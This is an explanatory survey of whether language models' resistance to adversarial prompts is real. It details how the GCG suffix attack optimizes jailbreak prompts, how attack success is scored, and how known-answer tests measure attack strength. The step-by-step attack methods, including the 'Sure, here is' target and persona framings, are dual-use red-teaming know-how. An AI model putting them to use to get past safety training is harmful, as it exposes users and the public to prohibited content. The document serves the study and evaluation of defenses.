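# Is language models' resistance to adversarial prompts real, or do current attacks search too weakly?

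## How optimized prompts are found and how success is measured

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, take in text and compute which text is likely to come next. Before releasing a model, companies train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to get the prohibited output anyway. People can write such prompts by hand, using role-play or an elaborate pretext. Researchers also use programs that search for them automatically to test how well the safety training holds. When a search finds no adversarial prompts, the model may have few or none, or the program may have missed them.

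### Tokens, embeddings and refusals

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model used in many of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Token space is the set of all finite sequences of tokens that a user can submit. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of (typically) thousands of numbers, and embedding space is the space of all such lists. Embedding space is continuous, and infinitely many points between the embeddings of two tokens correspond to no token. An attacker who can write directly into embedding space can use calculus to improve an input in small steps, which is not possible in text because text can only change by whole tokens.

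The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a prompt has one fixed reply. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so one prompt can have many replies.

Language models learn to refuse in the later stages of training. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), developers usually train a model on internet text, then fine-tune it on answers written by people, then adjust it further using human comparisons of its replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in the models of that period, safety training had mostly changed how a reply starts. When the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was given 330 harmful instructions,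 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its replies were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when safety-trained models were given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

### Who attacks, and with what access

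In a jailbreak attempt, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt to get prohibited instructions from a chatbot. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party who, for example, plants instructions in an email that an assistant will read. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly. It calls the use of planted text "indirect prompt injection" and also has "direct prompt injection", in which the user's own instructions override those of the application's designer. The same search methods can serve both jailbreaks and injections, but an injector usually works under tighter constraints because the planted text has to work when surrounded by material that the attacker does not control.

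Attacks also differ in how much access they require. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training). A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals and can only send queries and read the responses. Gray-box access is anything in between. Attacks that compute gradients need the weights. Attacks on embeddings need them too, because a chat window accepts only text. An attacker without the weights can still run the search on an open model and try the resulting text on a closed one.

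Researchers disagree about which setting to test. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, favor white-box tests because they allow the strongest attacks and so give the most accurate measure. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, called white-box robustness an aspiration at most, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the safety training away instead of searching for a prompt. That is a good argument about practical danger, but the white-box test is still the right one for finding out whether harmful prompts exist, because a prompt that works does so no matter who holds the weights.

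### Why attackers aim at the first words

The standard search method dates from 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, a suffix attack: it leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends a short string of tokens that the program is free to change. The program needs a number to improve. What the attacker wants is a harmful reply, but checking for one means generating the whole reply and having someone or something judge it, and that procedure has no usable gradient. So GCG works on a substitute, the token-forcing loss. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the prompt, suffix included, and $x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}$ for a fixed target reply of $H$ tokens. The loss is

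$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{*}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{*}_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

A loss of 0 would mean the model is certain to produce the target, and a loss of 4.6 means the chance is about 1%. Calculating the loss takes little computation, because running the model once on the prompt and target together gives every term of the sum.

Zou and colleagues chose "Sure, here is", followed by a description of what was requested, as the target for the start of the model's reply. They did not use a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, the one the attacker writes down may be unlikely for this model, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. "Sure" alone would not work as a target, because a suffix could elicit it by changing the subject and asking for a joke. Once a reply began with the longer opening,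 the models of 2023 tended to go on to answer the request, as one would expect from the experiments of Qi and colleagues.

### One step of GCG

The program starts from a suffix of 20 filler tokens. Each step then runs as follows.

1. It represents the token at each suffix position $i$ as a one-hot vector $e_{x_i}$, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding is a simple function of this vector, so the program can compute the gradient $\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}$. The gradient has one entry per vocabulary item. To a first approximation, swapping token $a$ for token $b$ changes the loss by the entry for $b$ minus the entry for $a$.
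2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative entries, the swaps that ought to lower the loss most.
3. It draws 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each of the 512 resulting prompts to get the true loss.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The exact test in the third stage is necessary because the gradient describes tiny changes and a swap is a large one. This test also takes most of the computation. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single swaps. The shortlists cut these to 5,120, and the program tests a tenth of them at each step, so the usual run of 500 steps takes 256,000 evaluations for one suffix. Jain and colleagues put the number at 513,000 for an attack on two models at once, which fits 512 candidates and one gradient computation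 per step on each model. They estimate that this is five to six orders of magnitude more than an attack on an image classifier needs. It still covers a tiny fraction of the about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so a failed search is weak evidence that no suffix works unless the gradient guided the search well.

Early results showed that how the search is steered greatly affects its success. GCG is a small change to an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position per step and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues ran both with the same number of evaluations on a demanding task, making a model output an exact harmful string. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, AutoPrompt succeeded for only 3% of the strings, which on its own would have suggested that the model was nearly immune, but GCG succeeded for 57%. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot of the time, AutoPrompt succeeded for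 25% and GCG for 88%.

Later work has changed parts of the procedure but usually starts from the 2023 formulation. For example, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) restates the same loss and one-hot gradient, then adds a signal from the model's internal activations.

### What counts as a success

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtains the prohibited output. This rate varies considerably with how testers collect and score the replies.

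An attack's measured success rate depends on how replies are judged. A common shortcut counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense and evasions. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same GCG attacks with the shortcut and with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the success rate was 93.3% with the shortcut and 62.6% with GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was 68.7% and 39.9%. A variant of GCG with more randomness in its choices seemed to do better on the Llama model, at 73.6% with the shortcut, but under GPT-4o the difference was within the noise. Checking for toxic words can also mislead, because it ignores the rest of the reply. Carlini and colleagues, who used this method, found a few replies in which the model swore and then immediately took it back. AI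 judges read the whole reply, but Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which such judges did only slightly better than chance, and note that a company can change the model behind a judge without warning.

The reported success rate also depends on how many tries an attack gets. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes found using open models on the commercial chatbots of 2023. Against GPT-3.5, a single suffix worked for 47.4% of requests. The rate rose to 86.6% when they counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked. For Google's PaLM 2, they also checked eight replies per prompt and counted a success in any of them. These are all legitimate measurements, but rates measured in different ways are not comparable, even when a table lists them together.

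The number of samples can make a larger difference than either. If a prompt draws a harmful reply with probability $p$, the chance of at least one in $k$ samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is one in a thousand, a single test will almost always look safe, but 10,000 samples will almost surely include a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without using any attack. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9% and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%, so models with similar rates on one reply can differ widely over many. Few evaluations take that many samples, but even a few help. *The Instability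 of Safety* (2025) reports that a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three replies per prompt.

A success rate can also hide differences between models at the top of its range. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), four open models all scored 0% on 100 harmful requests with greedy decoding. After 18 stock jailbreak rewordings, three of the four scored 100%. Those three still differed on a measure of how reachable harmful continuations are, with a Mistral model scoring 0.78 and two Qwen models scoring 0.91.

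Carlini and colleagues noted that when a model's replies are random, defining an adversarial prompt requires a threshold $\varepsilon$, and a prompt counts if the probability of a harmful reply exceeds it. With $\varepsilon$ somewhat below one in ten thousand, most of the plain requests in the Angell experiment were already adversarial prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, without any search.

### Two explanations for a failed attack

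A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to resist adversarial prompts. Shortly before GCG, Carlini and colleagues tested the best text attacks then available, letting them insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation to make the model produce toxic words. With the tokens after the user's question, the stronger attack, ARCA, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an early model without safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some. That gap could suggest that safety training helped, but with the tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training either.

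The researchers thought such failures could mean either that the safety-trained models are robust to adversarial inputs or that the attacks are too weak to show whether they are. They leaned toward the second explanation because the same attacks mostly failed on test problems with guaranteed solutions, and because doctored images broke comparable models every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

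GCG proved them right for that year's models. It obtained harmful replies from Vicuna-7B for 99% of requests, though on a somewhat different task. Its results suggest that it also missed some working prompts. When Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each request against Llama 2, they succeeded for 56% of requests. One suffix that they optimized on 25 requests together then worked for 84% of 100 requests not used in the optimization. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is loose, but many of the individual failures probably had a working suffix of the same length within the space GCG searched.

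Better attacks on 2023 models leave open whether later models are robust. Schwinn and colleagues argue that automated attacks still overestimate robustness, because skilled people outdid them and because their success rates often fell well short of 100% even on undefended language models. White-box attacks on undefended image classifiers, by comparison, succeed completely. Jain and colleagues were more cautious, and held that text optimizers might or might not improve quickly. The lowest success rate that Tan and colleagues report, 4.0% against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, is ambiguous. They tested 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the usual budget. They read the result as a sign that larger models are more robust, and suggest that the likely cause is a more complicated loss landscape in which good suffixes are harder to find. But a landscape that is hard to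 search could produce the same 4.0% whether a handful of adversarial prompts work on the model or a vast number do.

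## Four things "robust" can mean

The two explanations for a failed attack can be split into at least four. First, there may be no adversarial prompt of the length the attacker tried. Second, such prompts may exist but make up a tiny share of all prompts. Third, finding them may take more computing power than any attacker could get. Fourth, a better program could find them with the computing power attackers already have. The attack success rate can be the same in all four cases, but in the fourth the model isn't robust at all.

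### Formal definitions

Fix a model, a harmful request, a judge of replies and a suffix length $L$. If $V$ is the vocabulary, then $V^L$ is the set of all possible suffixes, and the successful ones are

$$S_L = \{x \in V^L : \Pr[\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{request followed by } x] > \varepsilon\}.$$

Without the threshold $\varepsilon$, every suffix would count as a successful attack on a model that samples from all its tokens. The threshold also limits how many calls an attack needs. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) points out that an attacker whose prompt works with probability $p$ needs about $1/p$ calls to the model to get one harmful reply.

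The density of successful suffixes is $\rho_L = |S_L| / |V|^L$. An attacker who tests random suffixes needs $1/\rho_L$ tests on average to find one that succeeds. For any other search program $A$, let $C_A$ be the average number of tests it needs to find a member of $S_L$. The four claims are as follows.

- Absence: $S_\ell$ is empty for every length $\ell \le L$.
- Rarity: $S_L$ has members, but $\rho_L$ is below some tiny number, such as $10^{-30}$.
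- Infeasibility: $S_L$ has members, but $C_A$ exceeds any budget an attacker could afford, for every possible program $A$.
- Missed prompts: $S_L$ has members and every program tried so far fails within an affordable budget, but some other program would succeed within it.

Infeasibility needs one more condition because, for any single model and request, there is always a program that prints a member of $S_L$ without searching, even if nobody knows which program it is. Cryptographers avoid this problem by fixing the attacker's program before drawing the secret key at random. Here, we can likewise fix the program first, then draw the request and the model's training seed at random, and require the program to fail on nearly every draw.

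Rarity means that few prompts work, which can be true alongside either infeasibility or missed prompts. If absence holds, the other three claims are false, but only for prompts up to the stated length. A model with no adversarial suffixes of 20 tokens could have many of 200 tokens.

### The same density at very different costs

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $1.3 \times 10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. If one in $10^{60}$ works, about $10^{30}$ adversarial suffixes exist, but random sampling would almost certainly never find one. A machine testing a billion random suffixes a second since the Big Bang would have made about $4 \times 10^{26}$ tests, with about a 4 in $10^{34}$ chance of finding even one that works.

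Whether a smarter program could find a successful suffix depends on how such suffixes are distributed and on whether the loss can be used to locate them. If they are scattered at random, the one nearest to a typical starting suffix differs from it in 13 of the 20 tokens. If the loss also can't be used to locate them, no program can do better than guessing.

Suppose instead that a suffix works whenever each position holds one of 32 suitable tokens, with a different list for each position. There are again about $10^{30}$ successes ($32^{20}$), with a density of $10^{-60}$. But if the loss drops each time one more position is right, the attacker can settle the positions one at a time. Each takes about 1,000 random tests, so the whole search takes about 20,000, less than a tenth of the number in a standard GCG run. If the loss drops only when all 20 positions are right, the search again takes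 about $10^{60}$ tests.

If adversarial prompts have a low density, random guessing will fail, but a search guided by a good objective can still find one with little compute. Even an exact count of adversarial prompts would therefore not be enough to determine how safe a model is.

### Whether harmful prompts must exist

A program that answers "No" to everything has no adversarial prompts, so any valid proof that a model has them needs a premise about what the model can still do. Several published proofs depend on premises close to their conclusions.

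The best known is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a probability distribution $P$ over text and write it as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .$$

Every sentence has a score for some behavior, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that sentences from $P_-$ have an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever text comes before. They also assume that the two parts stay distinguishable. After any amount of text drawn from $P_-$, their predictions for the next sentence must still differ by more than $\beta$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two parts assign. Then for any small $\eta$ there is a prompt of

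$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an average score below $\gamma + \eta$.

The proof works like updating a belief. Text in the style of $P_-$ is evidence that $P_-$ is producing the conversation, and each such sentence multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$, so the odds soon favor $P_-$ even when $\alpha$ is tiny. For the Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives prompt lengths of one to seven sentences.

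The weak point is the assumption that $\alpha$ stays the same however long the prompt is. The mixture implies that $P(s) \ge \alpha P_-(s)$ for every text $s$. But a model could always give the next bad sentence half the probability that $P_-$ gives it. After $n$ bad sentences, $P(s)$ would be $P_-(s)/2^n$, and $1/2^n$ eventually falls below any fixed $\alpha > 0$. This $P_-$ therefore can't be part of the model in the sense the theorem requires, even though the model still has some chance of behaving badly at every step. Wolf and colleagues conclude that safety training that weakens a behavior without removing it leaves the model open to attack. Their proof supports this only for models whose resistance wears off as bad text accumulates, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

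Wolf and colleagues could not extract $P_-$ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to show the bad side of agreeableness. Prompts sampled from this copy made the original chat model behave the same way after about three sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. This is good evidence that adversarial prompts existed for that model and were easy to find. However, the behavior was much milder than giving weapons instructions, and the scores covered only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues also proved, with an extra assumption, that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from $P_-$ work, but successful prompts could still be a vanishingly small share of all token sequences.

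Su and colleagues later gave a proof under the heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, and that the attacker can move the model's output probabilities some fixed distance toward the harmful region by rewording the query. Since there are many more ways to word a harmful answer than a refusal, most possible output distributions lie within that distance of the harmful region. The geometry is sound, but the proof assumes the attacker's power to move the output, which is most of what needed proving. The guaranteed probability of success also shrinks as training concentrates the model's outputs in the safest region, and it can drop to zero for a well-trained model.

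*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a more sweeping argument, adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem to claim that every set of guardrails misses some adversarial prompts, even when prompts have a maximum length. The unprovable truth in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length > $n$", where $x$ is a prompt, which is a fact about how far $x$ can be compressed. A filter can block $x$ without proving that fact, and in the proof $x$ even comes from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A program that always answers "No" is a counterexample to the claim that all guardrails miss some adversarial prompts, so this argument gives no reason to think that such prompts exist.

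*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a much firmer result, but it concerns embedding space. In most modern language models, each layer has the form $g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, where LN rescales its input to a bounded size, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is bounded too. To produce a chosen output $y$, an attacker needs an $x$ that equals $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. For a fixed $y$, the function $x \mapsto y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one point in that ball unmoved, and that point is the required input. The same holds for a stack of such layers, so for any chosen output vectors, some input vectors produce them, however the model was trained. Jiang and Haghtalab used this to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after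 GPT-2 was trained.

They acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to prompts, and the required input may be far from the embedding of any token. The theorem also holds both for models that resist every text prompt and for models that resist none, so it doesn't help us tell them apart.

### What short prompts can reach

Measurements avoid some of these assumptions. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrowed the reachable set from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. For a fixed piece of text $x_0$, the reachable set $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ contains every output that some prompt of at most $k$ tokens can make the model produce with greedy decoding. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the dataset's target outputs are unreachable in this sense.

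They tested three models without safety training, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on snippets of Wikipedia text. They put a prompt before each snippet and tried to make the model produce a chosen next token. With up to 10 prompt tokens, they could produce the token that actually came next in the text in more than 97% of 5,000 cases. They could produce the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Among the targets they reached, unlikely tokens did not need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones, and some of the least likely became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. A token's low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore poor evidence that an attacker can't raise it.

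A successful search proves that a prompt exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that none does. Bhargava and colleagues describe more than half of the evenly drawn targets as unreachable, though they also note that their search gives only a lower bound on the share that can be reached. They used GCG for prompts of four or more tokens, and Falcon's vocabulary allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of 10 tokens, which is too many to try them all. The true share of reachable targets could be anywhere from 46% to 100%.

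Getting a model to produce a particular token is also much easier than getting it to produce a particular reply. With greedy decoding, 20-token suffixes can produce at most about $10^{90}$ different replies to a request, one for each suffix. There are about $10^{450}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so nearly all of them are unreachable. This limit offers little protection, because any of a vast number of harmful replies would satisfy an attacker.

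Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can do to a single self-attention layer, the component that passes information between tokens. The fixed text contributes to the layer's output. If the part of this contribution at right angles to the desired output is larger than $k\gamma$, no $k$ prompt tokens can cancel it. Here $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights and the size of the embeddings. To prove that no adversarial prompt exists for a whole model, a bound like this would need to hold through dozens of layers and over many generated tokens.

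Sampling can provide a guarantee for a whole model, but a weaker one. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, sort a model's outputs into $N$ classes and ignore any class that appears with probability below $p$ when prompts come from a chosen distribution. They prove that

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples are enough to see all the remaining classes with probability at least $1-\delta$. With two classes, toxic and non-toxic, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 368 samples. With $p = 10^{-60}$, it is about $4 \times 10^{60}$. Cheng and colleagues found that models often could not be steered reliably even on simple tasks. That is a useful warning for people who write prompts, but their method supports only claims of rarity, and only for the kind of prompts sampled.

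### When a hard search counts as security

Much of computer security relies on search problems whose solutions exist but would take too long to find. A 128-bit encryption key has $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible values, and an attacker who guessed the right one would break the system. If adversarial prompts were comparably hard to find, it would hardly matter that they exist.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, accept that a defense can depend on computational difficulty, but they distinguish cryptographic-scale hardness from a few days of GPU time. They don't think a defense has real complexity-based security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. If one GPU tests 100 prompts a second, 1,000 GPUs test 8.6 billion in a day, or about $2^{33}$. A million such days would bring the total to about $2^{53}$, which is still far below cryptographic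 scale. The standard GCG run makes about $2^{18}$ tests, so its failure is almost no evidence of cryptographic-scale hardness.

Cryptographers also have better reasons to expect that a search will stay hard. They usually can't prove it, but they choose problems that specialists have tried for decades to solve, and they want nearly every randomly drawn key to be hard to find. Nobody has built a language model's refusals on a problem with such a record. Jiang and Haghtalab add that proving the search hard in the worst case would not protect a model, because attackers need to succeed on only some harmful requests.

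A claim that attacks are infeasible also has to hold for human attackers. According to Nasr and colleagues, purely algorithmic methods rarely find the best attacks on computer systems, and human experts still find jailbreaks where automated attacks on language models fail. They consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their own mix of methods, including a contest with more than 500 participants, got past 12 published defenses. So when GCG alone fails, it is more natural to conclude that it missed working prompts than that attacks are infeasible.

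A defender can still benefit if attackers need a long search to find a jailbreak. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit queries and close suspicious accounts, and an attack that takes millions of queries will put off most users. But this protection lasts only until someone finds a jailbreak and shares it. An encryption key usually opens one user's data, whereas anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and one suffix can work for many requests, as Zou and colleagues found.

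### Persuasive prompts and unreadable suffixes

GCG usually produces gibberish, while people write jailbreaks that make sense. Carlini and colleagues distinguished the two. They described role-play and similar tricks as social engineering, and did not try to keep their own optimized inputs meaningful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that many successful attacks use personas or conversations over several turns, which are hard to optimize automatically. One could argue that a model deceived by a convincing story has made an error of judgment, which is different from lacking robustness.

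For the four claims, it doesn't matter whether a prompt that draws a harmful reply is fluent or a string of nonsense. Programs can find fluent ones too. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks on RPO, a defense that adds an optimized protective text to the prompt. One successful attack presented the request as material for a spy thriller. The reinforcement learning method succeeded for 98% of requests, and a gradient-based attack succeeded for 96%.

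The distinction between an unreadable suffix and a story matters for judging whether a reply is an error. An unreadable suffix gives the model no reason to change its answer, so a harmful reply is plainly an error. But a story can change which answer is right, since a novelist may need a tense scene in a laboratory but not a working recipe. Su and colleagues' division of prompts into concept and query suggests a fair test. A prompt counts as a successful attack if the reply contains the same prohibited information as a reply to the plain request would, whatever the story around it.

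Rando and colleagues describe a prompt that is harder to classify. It asks the model to "please repeat" a harmful text, so the reply is harmful, but the attacker already had everything in it. A 20-token limit excludes most such prompts, because a long set of instructions doesn't fit, but it would also exclude many persuasive prompts. The spy-thriller prompt, for example, has more than 80 words, so it could work on a model that has no adversarial suffixes of 20 tokens.

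Fluent prompts also show that rarity gives little protection. If a writer has about 20 sensible choices for each token, there are about $10^{26}$ fluent texts of 20 tokens, which is roughly one in $10^{64}$ of all sequences of that length. If every one of them worked, successful prompts would still be about 10,000 times rarer than in the worked example, but a person would find one on the first attempt.

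## Measuring how strong a token search is

When an attack fails, testers can check the attack with a known-answer test, which runs it on a problem known to have a solution. If the attack misses solutions there, it may also be missing them on a safety-trained model, so its failures are weak evidence that the model resists attacks.

### Planted answers in image classifiers

The method comes from research on image classifiers, which tiny changes to an image can fool. Researchers had proposed hundreds of defenses by 2022, but only a handful had held up. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) blamed weak attacks in the original evaluations. Breaking a defense takes a lot of work, so they looked for an easier way to show that an evaluation was too weak to trust. They compared it to pointing out a mistake in one line of a proof,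 which takes much less work than disproving the theorem.

Their test plants an adversarial example in a slightly modified copy of the defended classifier. For each image, the steps are as follows.

1. The testers make altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the range of changes that the attacker may make, and at least one lies at the edge of that range.
2. They pass the copies through every layer of the classifier except the last, then train a new last layer to tell inner copies from edge copies.
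3. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial example, because it is within the permitted range and gets a different label from the original image. If the separation isn't perfect, the testers skip the image.
4. They run the original attack on the modified classifier and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The testers also try random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries, to check whether the planted examples are common enough to find by guessing.

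Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, and in 11 cases the attack from the original evaluation failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks, which passed the test. This is a good record, but most defenses of the time were eventually broken, so a test that flagged nearly all of them would have looked accurate anyway.

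### Rare outputs of GPT-2

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea to text to find out why existing attacks mostly failed on chatbots. Ideally, they would have picked a toxic output and used brute force to find a prompt that produces it, but that could have taken far too long. Instead, they started from prompts and worked backward to outputs.

Carlini and colleagues took a snippet of Wikipedia text, put many different token sequences in front of it, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. They tried every possible short sequence and, for longer ones, a random million. After a snippet such as "Barack", the model almost always continues with "Obama", but if the text in front is "The first name [", it is likely to close the bracket instead. They chose snippets with very few possible continuations and made the least likely one the target, fixing its probability at one in a million. The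 attack then had to find a sequence that produced the target, which their brute-force search had already shown to exist.

Eight sets of tests gave the attacker 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and varied the length of the target. ARCA, one of the two attacks tested, uses gradients averaged over several possible swaps to propose new tokens, then checks the proposals exactly. The other, GBDA, optimizes a smooth mixture of tokens at each position and samples text from the result. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

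Those scores are poor, because random guessing with one-in-a-million odds per guess would solve 11.1% of the tests after about 118,000 guesses and 63% after a million. But the attacks' designers had built them for easier tasks. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacks could control an output with a fixed snippet between it and the attack tokens.

### What passing and failing prove

A failure proves that the attack misses solutions that exist. It doesn't prove that a safety-trained model has any adversarial prompts. What it changes is how much one can learn from a failed attack on such a model. Suppose the odds are even that a working prompt exists, and that the attack finds existing prompts with probability $s$. After the attack fails, the probability that a working prompt exists is

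$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

ARCA's score of $s = 0.111$ lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%. A score of $s = 0.306$ lowers it to 41%. An attack that found 95% of existing solutions would lower it to 5%.

The calculation needs the value of $s$ for harmful replies from a safety-trained model, but the tests measured it for rare, harmless outputs from GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues argued that harmless targets are enough to show that an attack is weak, and that attacks which fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on safety-trained models. The first point is right, but their own results make the second less certain, because difficulty varied a lot even within GPT-2. When ARCA placed 30 tokens before a user's question, it made GPT-2 produce toxic words 67% of the time, more than twice its best score on the known-answer tests. Many toxic outputs may be easier to reach than the tests' targets,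 which the snippet made very unlikely. On a safety-trained model they may be harder to reach, so ARCA's test score could overestimate or underestimate $s$.

Zimmermann and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping nearly all of the defended model. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. A tester could instead train a secret trigger phrase into the safety-trained model and see whether the attack finds it. But the trigger might work only when every token is right, in which case the loss would not guide a search toward it. A strong attack could then fail the test and still find ordinary jailbreaks.

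Passing a known-answer test is weaker evidence about an attack than failing one. Some image defenses include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues noticed that an attack could pass their test while ignoring the detector, because the detector might rarely react to the modified problem. They added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an input that the detector flags, and required attacks to pass both. They still called passing only a necessary condition for a good attack. Similarly, an attack could pass every test on GPT-2, which has no trained refusals, and fail on a chatbot that has been trained to refuse.

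Brute force also limits which solutions a tester can plant. It can find targets that one sequence in a million produces, but it can't find working suffixes as rare as one in $10^{60}$, even if a vast number of them exist. An attack that finds common solutions may well miss rare ones.

Testers can get around this by setting a problem whose answer they already know. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) took a prompt, collected documents that a model had generated from it, and searched for another prompt that would make the model behave the same way. The original prompt is a perfect solution, so the best possible score is known in advance. GCG run from a cold start did about as well as GPT-4, which read the documents and guessed the prompt. GCG got clearly closer to the original when it started from GPT-4's guess than either had alone, so the cold-start run had stopped well short of what the same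 procedure could find.

Zimmermann and colleagues hold that a defense should count as not robust until a sound evaluation shows otherwise. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to rely on a defense, but it doesn't settle whether adversarial prompts exist. After a failed known-answer test, it is still possible either that there are none or that the search was too weak to find them.

### Why gradients guide token swaps poorly

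GCG uses gradients to choose which swaps to test. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive its ranking from a linear approximation. If $a$ is the embedding of the current token and $b$ is that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(a)\cdot(b-a).$$

This is accurate when $b$ is close to $a$. Doubling the distance doubles the predicted change in the loss but roughly quadruples the error. An attack on images can take short steps, but an attack on text has to jump to another token's embedding, however far away that is.

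The estimate also favors distant tokens. Xu and colleagues point out that it multiplies the length of the jump by how well the jump lines up with the direction of steepest descent. A token can therefore rank first because it is far away, even if its direction is mediocre, and the linear estimate is least reliable for long jumps. Their method first keeps the tokens with the best direction, then samples from those, preferring the ones with the largest predicted drop in loss. Their complete attack succeeded for 100% of requests on the Llama 2 chat model, against 54% for GCG. It also uses a different loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new ranking contributes.

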